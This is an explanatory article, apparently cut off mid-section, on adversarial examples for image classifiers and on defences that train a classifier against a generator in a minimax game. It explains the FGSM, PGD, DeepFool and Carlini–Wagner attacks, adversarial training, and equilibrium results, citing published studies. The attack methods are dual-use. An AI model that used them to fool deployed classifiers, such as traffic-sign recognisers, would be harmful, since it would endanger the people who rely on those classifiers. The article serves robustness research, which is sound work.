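# Training image classifiers against a generator in a minimax game as a defence against adversarial examples, and how the defence is evaluated

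## What are adversarial examples, and what is a generative adversarial network?

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as the digits 0 to 9 or the types of German road sign. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. The change is often too small for a person to notice. According to Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Szegedy and colleagues first noticed the effect in image classifiers. Researchers have proposed many defences since. One family of defences, which began in 2017, borrows from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which two neural networks train against each other. In these defences, the classifier trains against a second network that produces perturbations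 or altered images. Lindqvist and Izmailov (2020), in *Minimax Defense against Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, went furthest in adapting GANs by making the classifier itself one of the two networks.

### The classifier and its two gradients

A neural-network classifier is a function with many adjustable weights $\theta$. It takes the pixel values $x$ of an image and outputs a score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest probability. A loss function $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how bad the prediction is when the correct label is $y$. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class. It is close to zero when that probability is near 1 and grows as the probability falls.

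Training lowers the loss by changing the weights. The weight gradient, $\nabla_\theta L$, gives the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes, and gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a small step against it. The input gradient, $\nabla_x L$, is the derivative of the same loss with respect to the pixels, with the weights held fixed. Backpropagation computes both. A developer uses the weight gradient to improve the classifier on all images, while an attacker changes the pixels of one image along the input gradient to raise the loss and spoil the prediction. A differentiable network has an input gradient however it was trained, so an unusual training method does not by itself prevent an attacker from using it.

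### What the attacker knows, may change and wants

Whether a classifier resists attack depends on the attacker. A threat model specifies what the attacker knows, wants and is allowed to change. An attack is untargeted if the attacker wants any wrong answer, and targeted if they want a particular one, such as a stop sign labelled as a speed limit sign.

The attacker who knows the most is the hardest to defend against. In a white-box attack, the attacker computes the adversarial example with full knowledge of the deployed system, including its weights and its defence. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes an adversarial example on one network and tries it on another. This works because different networks tend to make the same mistakes. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy tested transfer between an ordinary digit classifier and one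 they had trained to resist attack. The resistant network misclassified 19.6% of the examples computed on the ordinary network, and the ordinary network misclassified 40.9% of those computed on the resistant one.

Transfer attacks are usually a weaker test than white-box attacks, so a good result against them doesn't show that a network resists white-box attacks. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) reported in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that their resistant network for handwritten digits was more than 89% accurate under the strongest white-box attacks they tried and more than 95% accurate under transfer attacks. For small colour photographs, the accuracies were 46% and 64%.

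Researchers measure the size of a perturbation $\delta$ with a norm. The $L_0$ norm counts the pixels that change, the $L_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of $\delta$, and the $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The perturbation budget, epsilon or $\varepsilon$, is the largest perturbation the threat model allows, measured in a stated norm. With an $L_\infty$ budget, the attacker may change every pixel, but none by more than $\varepsilon$. Carlini and Wagner point out that no such distance perfectly matches human perception of similarity.

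A budget also needs a pixel scale, because the same $\varepsilon$ can allow quite different attacks on different scales. Image files commonly store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and many researchers divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 on that scale is about 25 steps of brightness. Others stretch the values to run from −1 to 1, where the same change counts as 0.2. Wang and Yu (2019), in *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks*, did this with digit images but quoted their budget of 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale. Goodfellow and colleagues used an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 on colour photographs already rescaled to a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so their 0.1 is not 25 brightness steps.

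Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly under every change the budget allows. Nobody can try every change, so an attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Each success proves that an image is vulnerable, but the attack may miss changes that would fool the classifier on other images. One cause of such misses is gradient masking, in which a defence makes input gradients useless to an attack without removing the adversarial examples. Since 2020, researchers have used AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, as a common minimum test.

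### Four standard attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)).$$

It raises or lowers each pixel by $\varepsilon$, whichever increases the loss. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that an implementation then clips the result so that every value stays within the range of a valid image.

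Suppose a linear classifier with weights $w = (1, -1)$ receives the two-pixel image $x = (0.6, 0.4)$. Its score is $w \cdot x = 0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$. A positive score means class A and a negative score means class B, so the classifier correctly classifies the image as A. The loss rises as the score falls, so the input gradient points in the direction of $-w$ and its signs are $(-1, +1)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.15$, FGSM lowers the first pixel to 0.45 and raises the second to 0.55. The new score is $0.45 - 0.55 = -0.1$, so the classifier now classifies the image as B.

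With a budget of 0.05, the score would have dropped only to 0.1 and the answer would still have been A. FGSM finds the worst possible change for a linear classifier like this one, so no other attack with that budget could have succeeded on this image. A deep network's loss surface is curved, so another attack may succeed where FGSM fails.

The example also shows why large images are easy to attack. The score moved by 0.3, which is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 weights instead of two, and if each were 1 or −1, the same $\varepsilon$ would move the score by almost 118. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave linearly enough for many tiny changes to add up. In support, they reported that FGSM with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ made a maxout network, a kind of neural network, misclassify 89.4% of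 altered digits with an average confidence of 97.6%.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right).$$

$\alpha$ is a step size smaller than the budget, $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations, and $\Pi$ is the projection that returns the image to the nearest allowed point whenever a step leaves the set. The search usually begins at a random point within the budget. Wang and Yu, for instance, took ten steps of size $\varepsilon/4$.

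To test how good this search is, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs found many different perturbations with very similar losses. The researchers conjectured that no attack using only input gradients will do much better than PGD, but granted that isolated perturbations with much higher loss might exist. Their evidence comes from their own networks, on digits and small photographs, and may not apply to a defence with a different loss surface.

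FGSM and PGD look for the change that most increases the classifier's loss within a fixed budget. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack (CW) have no fixed budget and instead look for the smallest change that causes an error.

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) starts from the linear case, where the shortest way to change the label is to move the image straight towards the boundary between two classes. For a score $f(x)$ with weights $w$, the perturbation that reaches the boundary is $-f(x)\,w/\|w\|_2^2$. In the two-pixel example this is $-(0.2/2)(1,-1) = (-0.1, +0.1)$, which moves the image to $(0.5, 0.5)$, exactly on the boundary. Multiplying the perturbation by 1.02 moves the image across. For a deep network, DeepFool replaces the classifier with a linear approximation around the current image, steps to the nearest approximate boundary and repeats until the label changes.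 The procedure is greedy and may miss the smallest perturbation, but it comes much closer than FGSM. On a standard convolutional network for digits, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 0.2 times the length of the image. FGSM's averaged 1.0 times the length, with $\varepsilon$ set just high enough to fool the network on 90% of images.

CW handles the same search as an optimisation problem. In the notation of Carlini and Wagner, it solves

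$$\min_\delta \; \|\delta\|_p + c \cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad x + \delta \in [0,1]^n.$$

The function $f$ compares logits, and it is zero or negative only when the target class's logit is at least as high as every other class's. The constant $c$ sets how much weight the attack gives to reaching the target class relative to keeping the change small. If $c$ is too low, the attack stays near the original image and fails, and if it is too high, the attack succeeds with a larger change than necessary. A binary search therefore looks for the smallest $c$ that works. When comparing different choices of $f$, Carlini and Wagner ran 20 rounds of this search with 10,000 optimisation steps in each, which makes CW far slower than FGSM. The main version of the attack measures distance in $L_2$, and other versions use $L_0$ and $L_\infty$.

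An accuracy figure under DeepFool or CW is hard to interpret without a budget, meaning a limit on how much the attack may change the image. An attacker allowed a large enough change can turn a picture of a 3 into a picture of an 8. The natural result of these attacks is a distance, and an accuracy becomes meaningful when the paper also states the budget.

### Adversarial training

The best-known defence trains the classifier on adversarial examples made against its current weights. Mądry and colleagues wrote its aim as a single formula:

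$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over images and their labels. The inner maximisation, inside the brackets, finds the allowed perturbation of each image that raises the loss most under the present weights. The outer minimisation then adjusts the weights to lower that worst-case loss. If the loss were small for every perturbation in $S$, no attack within the budget could succeed. In practice the inner search is only approximate, whether it uses one FGSM step or many PGD steps, so the strength of the guarantee depends on how close the search comes to the true maximum.

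An early version of adversarial training, from Goodfellow and colleagues, gave equal weight to the loss on clean images and the loss on FGSM examples. It cut their maxout network's error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. When they trained a network with random noise of the same size instead, its error rate was still 86.2%. The benefit came from choosing changes that increase the loss, since the effects of random changes to many pixels largely cancel out.

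### The game between a generator and a discriminator

A GAN solves a different problem, that of producing new images that resemble those in a given collection. In the original design, by Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, a generator $G$ takes a list of random numbers $z$ and outputs an image. A discriminator $D$ takes an image and outputs its estimated probability that the image came from the real collection and not from the generator. The two play for the value

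$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))],$$

where $x$ ranges over real images. Training the discriminator raises $V$, by moving its output towards 1 on real images and towards 0 on generated ones. Training the generator lowers $V$, and it can do so only through the second term, by making images to which the discriminator gives a high probability.

In practice, training alternates between one or more updates to the discriminator's weights and one update to the generator's. To update the generator, backpropagation first computes how the discriminator's output would change with each pixel of the generated image, and then how each of the generator's weights affects those pixels. The generator thus learns from a gradient with respect to pixels, the kind that FGSM and PGD also use.

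Goodfellow and colleagues proved that if $G$ and $D$ could be any functions, the game would have one solution. The generator would reproduce the distribution of the real images, and the discriminator would output 1/2 everywhere because it could not tell real images from generated ones. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), an introduction to GANs, classes this as a zero-sum or minimax game, meaning that the players' costs always sum to zero. It also explains that the convergence result does not carry over to real systems, because the proof depends on convexity and on updating the functions directly, whereas training updates the weights of deep networks. Training can also stall if the discriminator gets too far ahead, since the generator then has almost no gradient to learn from. A generator that trains too long against an unchanged discriminator can collapse into making nearly the same image every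 time.

"Adversarial" has different meanings in "adversarial example" and "generative adversarial network". The generator in the original GAN does not disguise an existing image or work within a perturbation budget, and the discriminator separates real images from generated ones without sorting them into classes such as "cat" or "truck". Using the game as a defence requires changing the generator, the discriminator or both. Wang and Yu use an attacking generator, a network that outputs perturbations meant to make the classifier err, and replace the discriminator with an ordinary classifier. Lindqvist and Izmailov use a reconstructing generator, which redraws the input image before classification, and give the discriminator class labels.

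### The three image collections

Lindqvist and Izmailov tested their defence with CW, DeepFool and FGSM on three public datasets. One of these, MNIST, contains 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, all in grey and 28 by 28 pixels (LeCun, Cortes and Burges, *The MNIST Database*). Nearly every pixel is either ink or background, so a person can still read a digit after a change that would ruin a photograph, and perturbation budgets as large as 0.3 are common.

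CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, all in colour and 32 by 32 pixels. Its ten classes include cats, ships and trucks (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*).

The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark covers 43 classes of sign. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, in *Man vs. Computer*, extracted the images from about ten hours of daytime driving video. They took 30 images of each physical sign and put all 30 in either the training set or the test set. The dataset-sharing platform Hugging Face lists 39,209 training and 12,630 test images, but not every paper uses this split. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) uses 26,640 training images. *Securing Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses 31,367 images for training and 7,842 for evaluation. These add up to exactly the official training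 set, so its accuracies probably do not refer to the official test images. In all three collections, the usual attacks alter stored pixel values, which is different from putting a sticker on a roadside sign.

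## Why should a game against a generator make a classifier harder to fool?

Adversarial training needs new adversarial examples every time the classifier's weights change. With ten-step PGD, each image requires ten rounds of backpropagation before the classifier can train on the result. A generator replaces these separate searches with one neural network that takes an image and outputs a perturbation in a single forward pass. Its weights carry over from one training step to the next, so what worked on earlier images can help with later ones. The developer must also train the generator, which requires backpropagation through both networks, so the saving in computation is smaller than the single forward pass suggests.

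The hope is that a classifier that withstands a good generator will also withstand other attacks with the same budget. Whether it does depends on how close the generator comes to finding the worst perturbation of each image.

### One network in place of many searches

Wang and Yu compared two versions of the classifier's loss under attack. One, $R_{\text{adv}}(\theta)$, is the worst-case loss that adversarial training tries to lower, summed over the images, with a separate perturbation for each. In the other, the attacker picks only the weights $\phi$ of a generator $G_\phi$, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1, and the same weights must serve every image:

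$$R_G(\theta) = \max_\phi \sum_i L(\theta, x_i + \varepsilon G_\phi(x_i), y_i).$$

$R_G$ never exceeds $R_{\text{adv}}$. For any generator weights $\phi$, the budget allows the perturbation $\varepsilon G_\phi(x_i)$, so the loss it causes on image $i$ is at most the largest loss that any allowed perturbation could cause. This bound holds for every image, so it also holds for the sum, even when $\phi$ is chosen to maximize that sum.

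Two images are enough to show the gap. The linear classifier from the two-pixel example has weights $w = (1, -1)$ and two classes, + and −. With a budget of 0.15, adding $(-0.15, +0.15)$ flipped the image $(0.6, 0.4)$, which has the label + and a score of 0.2. A second image, $(0.4, 0.6)$, has the label − and a score of −0.2, so the classifier also gets it right. An attacker who treats the images separately can add $(+0.15, -0.15)$ to the second image and raise its score to 0.1. The classifier then gets both images wrong, and its accuracy is 0%.

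Suppose instead that the attacker uses a simple generator that adds the same noise to both images. The noise shifts both scores by the same amount, at most 0.3 in either direction. The classifier gets the first image wrong only if the score falls by more than 0.2, and the second only if it rises by more than 0.2. The same noise can't do both, so the accuracy against the best such generator is 50%. The average two-class cross-entropy loss per image is also lower, at 0.61 under the best shared perturbation compared with 0.74 under the separate ones.

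A developer who tested only against this generator would report 50% robust accuracy when the true figure is zero. Training has the same problem. It lowers $R_G$, but lowering a lower bound need not lower the quantity it bounds, so a classifier can win the game without being robust. Ordinary adversarial training has a milder form of this weakness, since PGD may also miss the worst perturbation, but PGD at least runs a new search for each image.

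A practical generator takes the image as input and can output different noise for each one, so it could flip both images here. But it has a limited number of weights, and training may leave them far from optimal. Wang and Yu accepted the restriction deliberately. They argued that a shared network resembles an attacker who does not know the classifier's weights, and that minimising the full worst-case loss lowers accuracy on clean images. By that reasoning, their game is meant to improve resistance to transfer attacks more than to white-box attacks.

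### Minimax, maximin and saddle points

Write $f(\theta, \phi)$ for the loss when the classifier has weights $\theta$ and the attacking network has weights $\phi$. The defender wants $f$ to be low and the attacker wants it to be high. In the minimax problem, $\min_\theta \max_\phi f$, the defender commits first and the attacker replies with full knowledge of $\theta$. In the maximin problem, $\max_\phi \min_\theta f$, the attacker commits first. Moving second can only help, so

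$$\max_\phi \min_\theta f(\theta,\phi) \;\le\; \min_\theta \max_\phi f(\theta,\phi).$$

This is because, for any pair $\theta'$ and $\phi'$, $\min_\theta f(\theta,\phi') \le f(\theta',\phi') \le \max_\phi f(\theta',\phi)$. The inequality between the left and right sides holds for every pair, including the $\phi'$ that makes the left side largest and the $\theta'$ that makes the right side smallest.

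White-box robustness is a minimax problem, because a deployed classifier has fixed weights and the attacker responds to them. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan point out in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (2019) that adversarial training and GANs are both sequential games of this kind. Game theorists call the solution a Stackelberg equilibrium. The paper gives $\sin(x+y)$ as an example of a game with no Nash equilibrium. The player who moves second can set the sum to any value, so the minimax value is 1 and the maximin value is −1.

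A saddle point, or Nash equilibrium, is a pair $(\theta^*, \phi^*)$ from which neither player gains by moving alone:

$$f(\theta^*, \phi) \le f(\theta^*, \phi^*) \le f(\theta, \phi^*) \quad \text{for all } \theta, \phi.$$

If a saddle point exists, the minimax and maximin values are equal, so it doesn't matter which player moves first. The two values are also equal, under mild conditions, when $f$ is convex in $\theta$ and concave in $\phi$, but the losses of deep networks have neither property.

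The order of moves can matter in practice even when the attacker learns very little. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) compares games in which both sides choose at once with games in which the attacker first learns whether the model has a defence. In some of the comparisons, the attacker's knowledge lowered the model's accuracy under attack.

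GAN-style training alternates gradient steps, down for one network and up for the other, and these steps may not lead to a minimax point. Suppose the defender controls $\theta$ and tries to lower $f = \theta\phi$, while the attacker controls $\phi$ and tries to raise it. The saddle point is $(0,0)$. With a step size of 1, the defender replaces $\theta$ with $\theta - \phi$, and the attacker then replaces $\phi$ with $\phi + \theta$. Starting from $(1,1)$, the pair moves to $(0,1)$, $(-1,0)$, $(-1,-1)$, $(0,-1)$, $(1,0)$ and back to $(1,1)$. With smaller steps, the pair circles the saddle point more slowly but still never reaches it.

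Jin and colleagues proved that gradient training can also converge to stable points that are neither minimax nor maximin, even locally. They found that as the attacker's steps become much larger than the defender's, the stable points become local minimax points, apart from some degenerate cases. This gives developers a reason to update the generator more often than the classifier. However, Zhang, Poupart and Yu (2020), in *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games*, concluded that gradient methods often fail to reach minimax points when those degenerate cases are included.

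### Eighty rounds of attack and retraining

In *Machine vs Machine*, Hamm and Mehra (2017) tested what happens when attacker and defender each respond only to the other's last move. They trained a convolutional network on MNIST digits with pixel values from −1 to 1, then attacked it with FGSM, changing each pixel by at most 0.1, or about 13 of 255 brightness steps. The attack raised the error rate from 2.6% to 44.6%. Retraining on an equal mix of clean and attacked digits cut the error on that attack to 1.0%, but a second FGSM attack, computed on the retrained network, raised the error rate to 40.4%. Hamm and Mehra repeated the exchange for 80 rounds.

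Error rates on MNIST at a budget of 0.1 (%):

| Classifier | Clean digits | First attack | Second attack | New FGSM attack on this classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 2.6 | 44.6 | 7.3 | 44.6 |
| Retrained once | 0.8 | 1.0 | 40.4 | 43.5 |
| Retrained twice | 1.1 | 31.1 | 0.9 | 44.2 |
| Retrained 80 times | 0.7 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 11.7 |
| Minimax training without penalty | 0.9 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
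| Minimax training with penalty | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The second attack targeted the classifier retrained once, so the 40.4% and 43.5% in that row should be equal. Hamm and Mehra do not explain the difference, but either figure supports the same conclusion.

Each classifier resisted the attack it had just trained on but little else. The second retraining undid much of the first, raising the error on the first attack back up to 31.1%. Eighty rounds helped, but a new attack still caused an error rate of 11.7%.

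The results at a budget of 0.4 are more worrying, because the classifier from round 80 misclassified only 3.1% of digits under a new FGSM attack but 68.8% of the digits produced by the first attack. Those older digits lie within the same budget, so the worst-case error was at least 68.8%, and the new attack missed most of the errors.

### Anticipating the next attack

Hamm and Mehra concluded that the defender should choose weights in expectation of the attacker's reply. Suppose the attacker moves each image along its input gradient, so that $z_i = x_i + \varepsilon \nabla_x L(\theta, x_i, y_i)$. A small change in $\theta$ then has two effects. It changes the loss on the attacked images as they stand, and it changes the input gradient, which determines where the attacker will move the images next. Ordinary adversarial training takes account only of the first effect. When Hamm and Mehra added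 the second by the chain rule, the total matched the gradient of

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N L(\theta, z_i, y_i) + \frac{\varepsilon}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^N \left\| \nabla_{z} L(\theta, z_i, y_i) \right\|^2 ,$$

where $N$ is the number of images. The added term penalises a loss that changes steeply with the pixels, because the next attack could exploit the slope. Training alternates between one FGSM step on the images and one gradient step on this objective.

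The resulting classifier had a worst error of 2.5% across the FGSM attacks in the table, down from 11.7% after the 80 rounds. The same procedure without the penalty had a worst error of 4.4%, so most of the improvement came from the rest of the procedure. At a budget of 0.3, the penalty raised the worst error slightly, from 13.0% to 14.4%, but at 0.4 it made the worst error much lower, 22.1% instead of 35.5%.

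A low error under FGSM is weak evidence for this defence in particular, because the penalty shrinks the input gradient near the training images and FGSM relies on that gradient. Hamm and Mehra therefore built an attack network with three fully connected layers of 300 units. It takes a digit and its correct label, and outputs an altered digit within the budget. They trained a new copy against each finished classifier. Against the classifier with the gradient penalty, it raised the error at a budget of 0.1 from 2.5% to 49.8%. At a budget of 0.2, the error reached 95.6%.

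They then trained a classifier against the attack network itself, with both networks learning together. The penalty has the same form as before, but it uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the attack network's weights:

$$f(\theta,\phi) + \frac{\sigma}{2}\left\|\nabla_\phi f(\theta,\phi)\right\|^2 .$$

Here $\sigma$ is the size of the attack network's gradient step in the derivation. The penalty discourages classifier weights that would let the attack network gain a lot from its next update. Hamm and Mehra tested each kind of classifier against both kinds of attack on MNIST and, in an appendix, on CIFAR-10.

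Error rates at the smallest budget tested, 0.1 for MNIST and 0.05 for CIFAR-10 (%):

| Classifier trained against | MNIST, FGSM | MNIST, attack network | CIFAR-10, FGSM | CIFAR-10, attack network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.6 | 69.7 | 76.6 | 50.4 |
| FGSM, with gradient penalty | 2.5 | 49.8 | 48.1 | 34.3 |
| Attack network | 5.8 | 1.0 | 73.1 | 23.9 |

On MNIST, training against the generator worked better than training against FGSM. A classifier trained against the generator also did well under FGSM attacks, which were not used in its training, while one trained against FGSM did badly under the generator's attacks.

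The CIFAR-10 results suggest the opposite. The classifier trained against the attack network misclassified 23.9% of photographs under that attack, close to the undefended classifier's 22.2% with no attack. Under FGSM it misclassified 73.1%, hardly better than the undefended classifier's 76.6%. As in the two-image example, the restricted attacker left most of the dangerous perturbations unexplored. Even against the undefended classifier, the attack network caused fewer errors than FGSM, possibly because a small fully connected network is poorly suited to altering colour photographs.

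Hamm and Mehra also compared their method with plain alternating gradient steps, as in a GAN. On MNIST at a budget of 0.4, a newly trained attack network caused error rates of 89.7% with alternating steps and 36.4% with their method. At 0.1, both methods had an error rate of 1.0%, and on CIFAR-10 the two methods had nearly the same error rates at every budget. The evidence for their penalty therefore comes mainly from MNIST with large perturbations. They report no error rates under a many-step attack such as PGD, so even their lowest figures may be too optimistic.

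They accepted that a defence against one class of attack may fail against another. To address this, they proposed minimising the largest loss over several attack types, including more than one design of attack network, but did not do this because of the computation required.

### Does the game have an equilibrium?

Later work examined whether the game has a stable solution that training could reach. The answer depends on what the attacker may do and whether the players may choose their strategies at random.

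In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) studied classifiers and attackers that make no random choices. If the attacker faces no penalty for perturbing inputs, a trivial equilibrium can exist. For example, if two classes have bell-shaped distributions on a line, the attacker pushes every point towards the boundary, and the defender cannot do better by moving the boundary.

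Pinot and colleagues then gave the attacker a small penalty for moving points, and proved that the game no longer has an equilibrium. With the penalty, the attacker moves only the points that can cross the boundary. This leaves a strip beside the boundary with no points from one class, so the defender's best reply is to assign that strip to the other class. That moves the boundary, and the old attack is no longer the best one.

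Allowing random choices restores a solution to the game. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example on a line. Half of the data sits at 0 with the label −, and a quarter sits at each of −1 and +1 with the label +. The attacker may move any point by up to 1. The defender has two classifiers, one that answers + only below −1/2 and one that answers + only above 1/2. If the defender uses either one alone, the attacker can make it misclassify every point.

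If the defender tosses a coin to choose between the two classifiers, the attacker must guess which way to move the points at 0 and succeeds half the time, so the error falls to 3/4. If the attacker also tosses a coin, neither side can improve by changing its strategy. The example works only if the defender is limited to these two classifiers, because one that always answered − would be wrong only half the time.

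Meunier and colleagues proved that for any bounded loss satisfying a mild continuity condition, the minimax and maximin values are equal when both sides can randomise, so the game has at least an approximate equilibrium. The classifiers in GAN-style defences usually have one fixed set of weights, so the theorem does not guarantee an equilibrium for them.

In *Adversarial Example Games*, Bose, Gidel and colleagues (2020) analysed a game much closer to the one these defences use. Their generator takes an image, its label and a list of random numbers, and plays against a classifier that learns to label the generator's images correctly. They wanted to build strong attacks on classifiers the attacker has never seen, but the mathematics applies to both players.

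Bose and colleagues proved that the order of play does not matter if four conditions hold. The loss must be convex in the classifier's output, and the distance that defines the budget must be convex. The generator must be able to represent any function within the budget, and the set of available classifiers must be convex, meaning that a weighted average of any two classifiers in the set also belongs to it. Linear classifiers satisfy the last condition. Neural networks of a fixed design do not, but Bose and colleagues argue that they come close enough for the equilibrium to be a sensible target, while leaving open whether gradient training reaches it.

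For two classes and a linear classifier, they worked out the optimal generator exactly. It adds $-y\,\varepsilon\,\text{sign}(w^*)$ to an image with label $y = \pm 1$, where $w^*$ are the classifier's weights at equilibrium, all nonzero. With the weights of the two-image example, this formula gives $(-0.15, +0.15)$ for the image labelled + and $(+0.15, -0.15)$ for the image labelled −, the same perturbations that flipped the classification of both images. A generator that receives the label can therefore close the gap between $R_G$ and $R_{\text{adv}}$ in this simple case.

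### Why training may miss the equilibrium

An equilibrium helps only if training reaches it. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) presents a simple game in which a good equilibrium exists but adversarial training may fail to reach it. The classifier is linear, and the attacker may perturb images even when this does not change the classifier's answer, so the result of Pinot and colleagues does not apply.

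They call a feature non-robust if its average value is no larger than the budget. Suppose a feature averages 0.01 for one class and −0.01 for the other, and the budget is 0.02. If a classifier gives this feature a positive weight, the attacker can shift the first class's average to −0.01. A classifier retrained on the shifted data gives the feature a negative weight. The attacker then shifts the first class's average up to 0.03, and retraining makes the weight positive again. If there are many such features, the weights never converge.

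At equilibrium, the attacker moves the feature's average by exactly 0.01, to zero, which is less than its budget allows. The feature then carries no information, so the classifier ignores it. Balcan and colleagues proved that every equilibrium of this game leads to the same classifier, which gives no weight to any non-robust feature.

They tested the theory on artificial data with one strong feature, which was right 70% of the time, and 2,000 weak ones. Adversarial training produced a classifier with 100% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. They also substituted the formula for the worst perturbation into the loss, so that each update took account of the attacker's reply. That classifier scored 70% on both measures. Hamm and Mehra's penalty also accounts for the attacker's reply, but only approximately, because a deep network has no formula for the worst perturbation.

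The failure is worst when each player responds fully to the other. Balcan and colleagues trained classifiers to tell the digits 0 and 1 apart, usually giving the classifier five gradient steps per round. After ten rounds, adversarial training had reached about 20% robust accuracy, compared with about 80% for the direct method. With one step per round, the two methods did about equally well, so developers who alternate small updates may avoid much of the problem.

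It is unclear how far such results apply to deep networks. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) notes that earlier theory studied the equilibria of adversarial training only for toy models, such as linear ones, and for players that do not change over time.

### An attacker with the wrong objective

In all the training methods above, the attacker tries to raise the same loss that the defender tries to lower. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argue that this is a mistake. Lowering cross-entropy helps the defender because it is an upper bound on the classification error, but raising that bound need not produce the errors the attacker is trying to cause.

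In their example with ten classes, one perturbation leaves the correct class with a probability of 0.11, one other class with 0.09 and the remaining eight with 0.10 each. The classifier is still right, although the cross-entropy loss is 2.21. Another perturbation gives the correct class 0.49 and one wrong class 0.51, which makes the classifier wrong with a loss of only 0.71. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy would choose the first perturbation and miss the adversarial example.

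Robey and colleagues trained the defender to minimise cross-entropy but had the attacker maximise the margin, which is the highest logit of any wrong class minus the logit of the correct class. An adversarial example exists within the budget if and only if the largest margin there is positive. Their attack searches once for each wrong class and keeps the result with the largest margin. On nine leading CIFAR-10 defences, with a budget of 8/255, the attack came within 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack's estimate of robust accuracy while using fewer steps.

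The change improved the defence less. Robey and colleagues trained one network with ten-step PGD and another with the ten-step margin attack, then tested both with APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. At their best points in training, the first network was 44.36% accurate and the second was 44.32% accurate. The margin attack helped later in training, when the first network's accuracy under PGD fell from 46.74% to 39.90% while the second's stayed close to 45%.

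They also trained a network against FGSM alone. At the end of training, it was 94.22% accurate under FGSM, higher than its 75.43% accuracy on clean images, but its accuracy was 1.49% under ten-step PGD and zero under APGD.

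## How are a classifier and an attacking generator trained together?

Researchers first trained attack networks against classifiers whose weights stayed fixed. In *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, Baluja and Fischer (2017) trained ten on MNIST, one for each digit, to alter any image so that the classifier would label it as that digit. The loss added the distance between the altered and original images, multiplied by a weight $\beta$, to a term that was small when the classifier ranked the target digit first and kept the remaining digits in their old order. Their simplest design succeeded on 95.9% of images with $\beta = 0.001$, but on only 69.1% with $\beta = 0.01$, which kept the altered images closer to the originals. The attacks transferred poorly. Attack networks with a success rate of 82.5% against the classifier they were trained against had success rates between 7.7% and 28.9%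 against four others.

Baluja and Fischer also proposed a defence but did not test it. A developer would train several attack networks against a snapshot of the classifier, mix their output into the training images, and replace any attack network that stopped working.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, introduced a version called AdvGAN. It adds a discriminator that learns to tell altered images from originals, so the generator's changes must look realistic as well as fool the classifier. The classifier under attack is a third network, and its weights stay fixed. On MNIST with a perturbation limit of 0.3, the attack succeeded 98.3% of the time with the discriminator and 91.1% without it. Once trained, the generator produced 1,000 adversarial examples in under 0.01 seconds, compared with 0.06 seconds for FGSM and more than three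 hours for an optimisation attack similar to CW. A public MNIST network that Mądry's group had trained with PGD was 88.93% accurate under AdvGAN's attack and 93.66% accurate under the PGD attack in the same comparison.

A trained network can therefore be a strong attacker, at least when it is trained long enough against a fixed classifier. In joint training, the classifier changes after every few generator updates, so the generator must keep adapting to it.

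### The Generative Adversarial Trainer

Lee, Han and Lee (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Trainer*, trained both networks together on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. Their generator takes as input a gradient image $\Delta$ rather than the photograph itself. $\Delta$ is an array of the same size as the photograph that gives the rate at which the probability of the correct class changes with each pixel value. It differs from the input gradient that FGSM uses only in sign and scale. FGSM turns the gradient into a perturbation by a fixed rule, whereas the generator learns its own rule.

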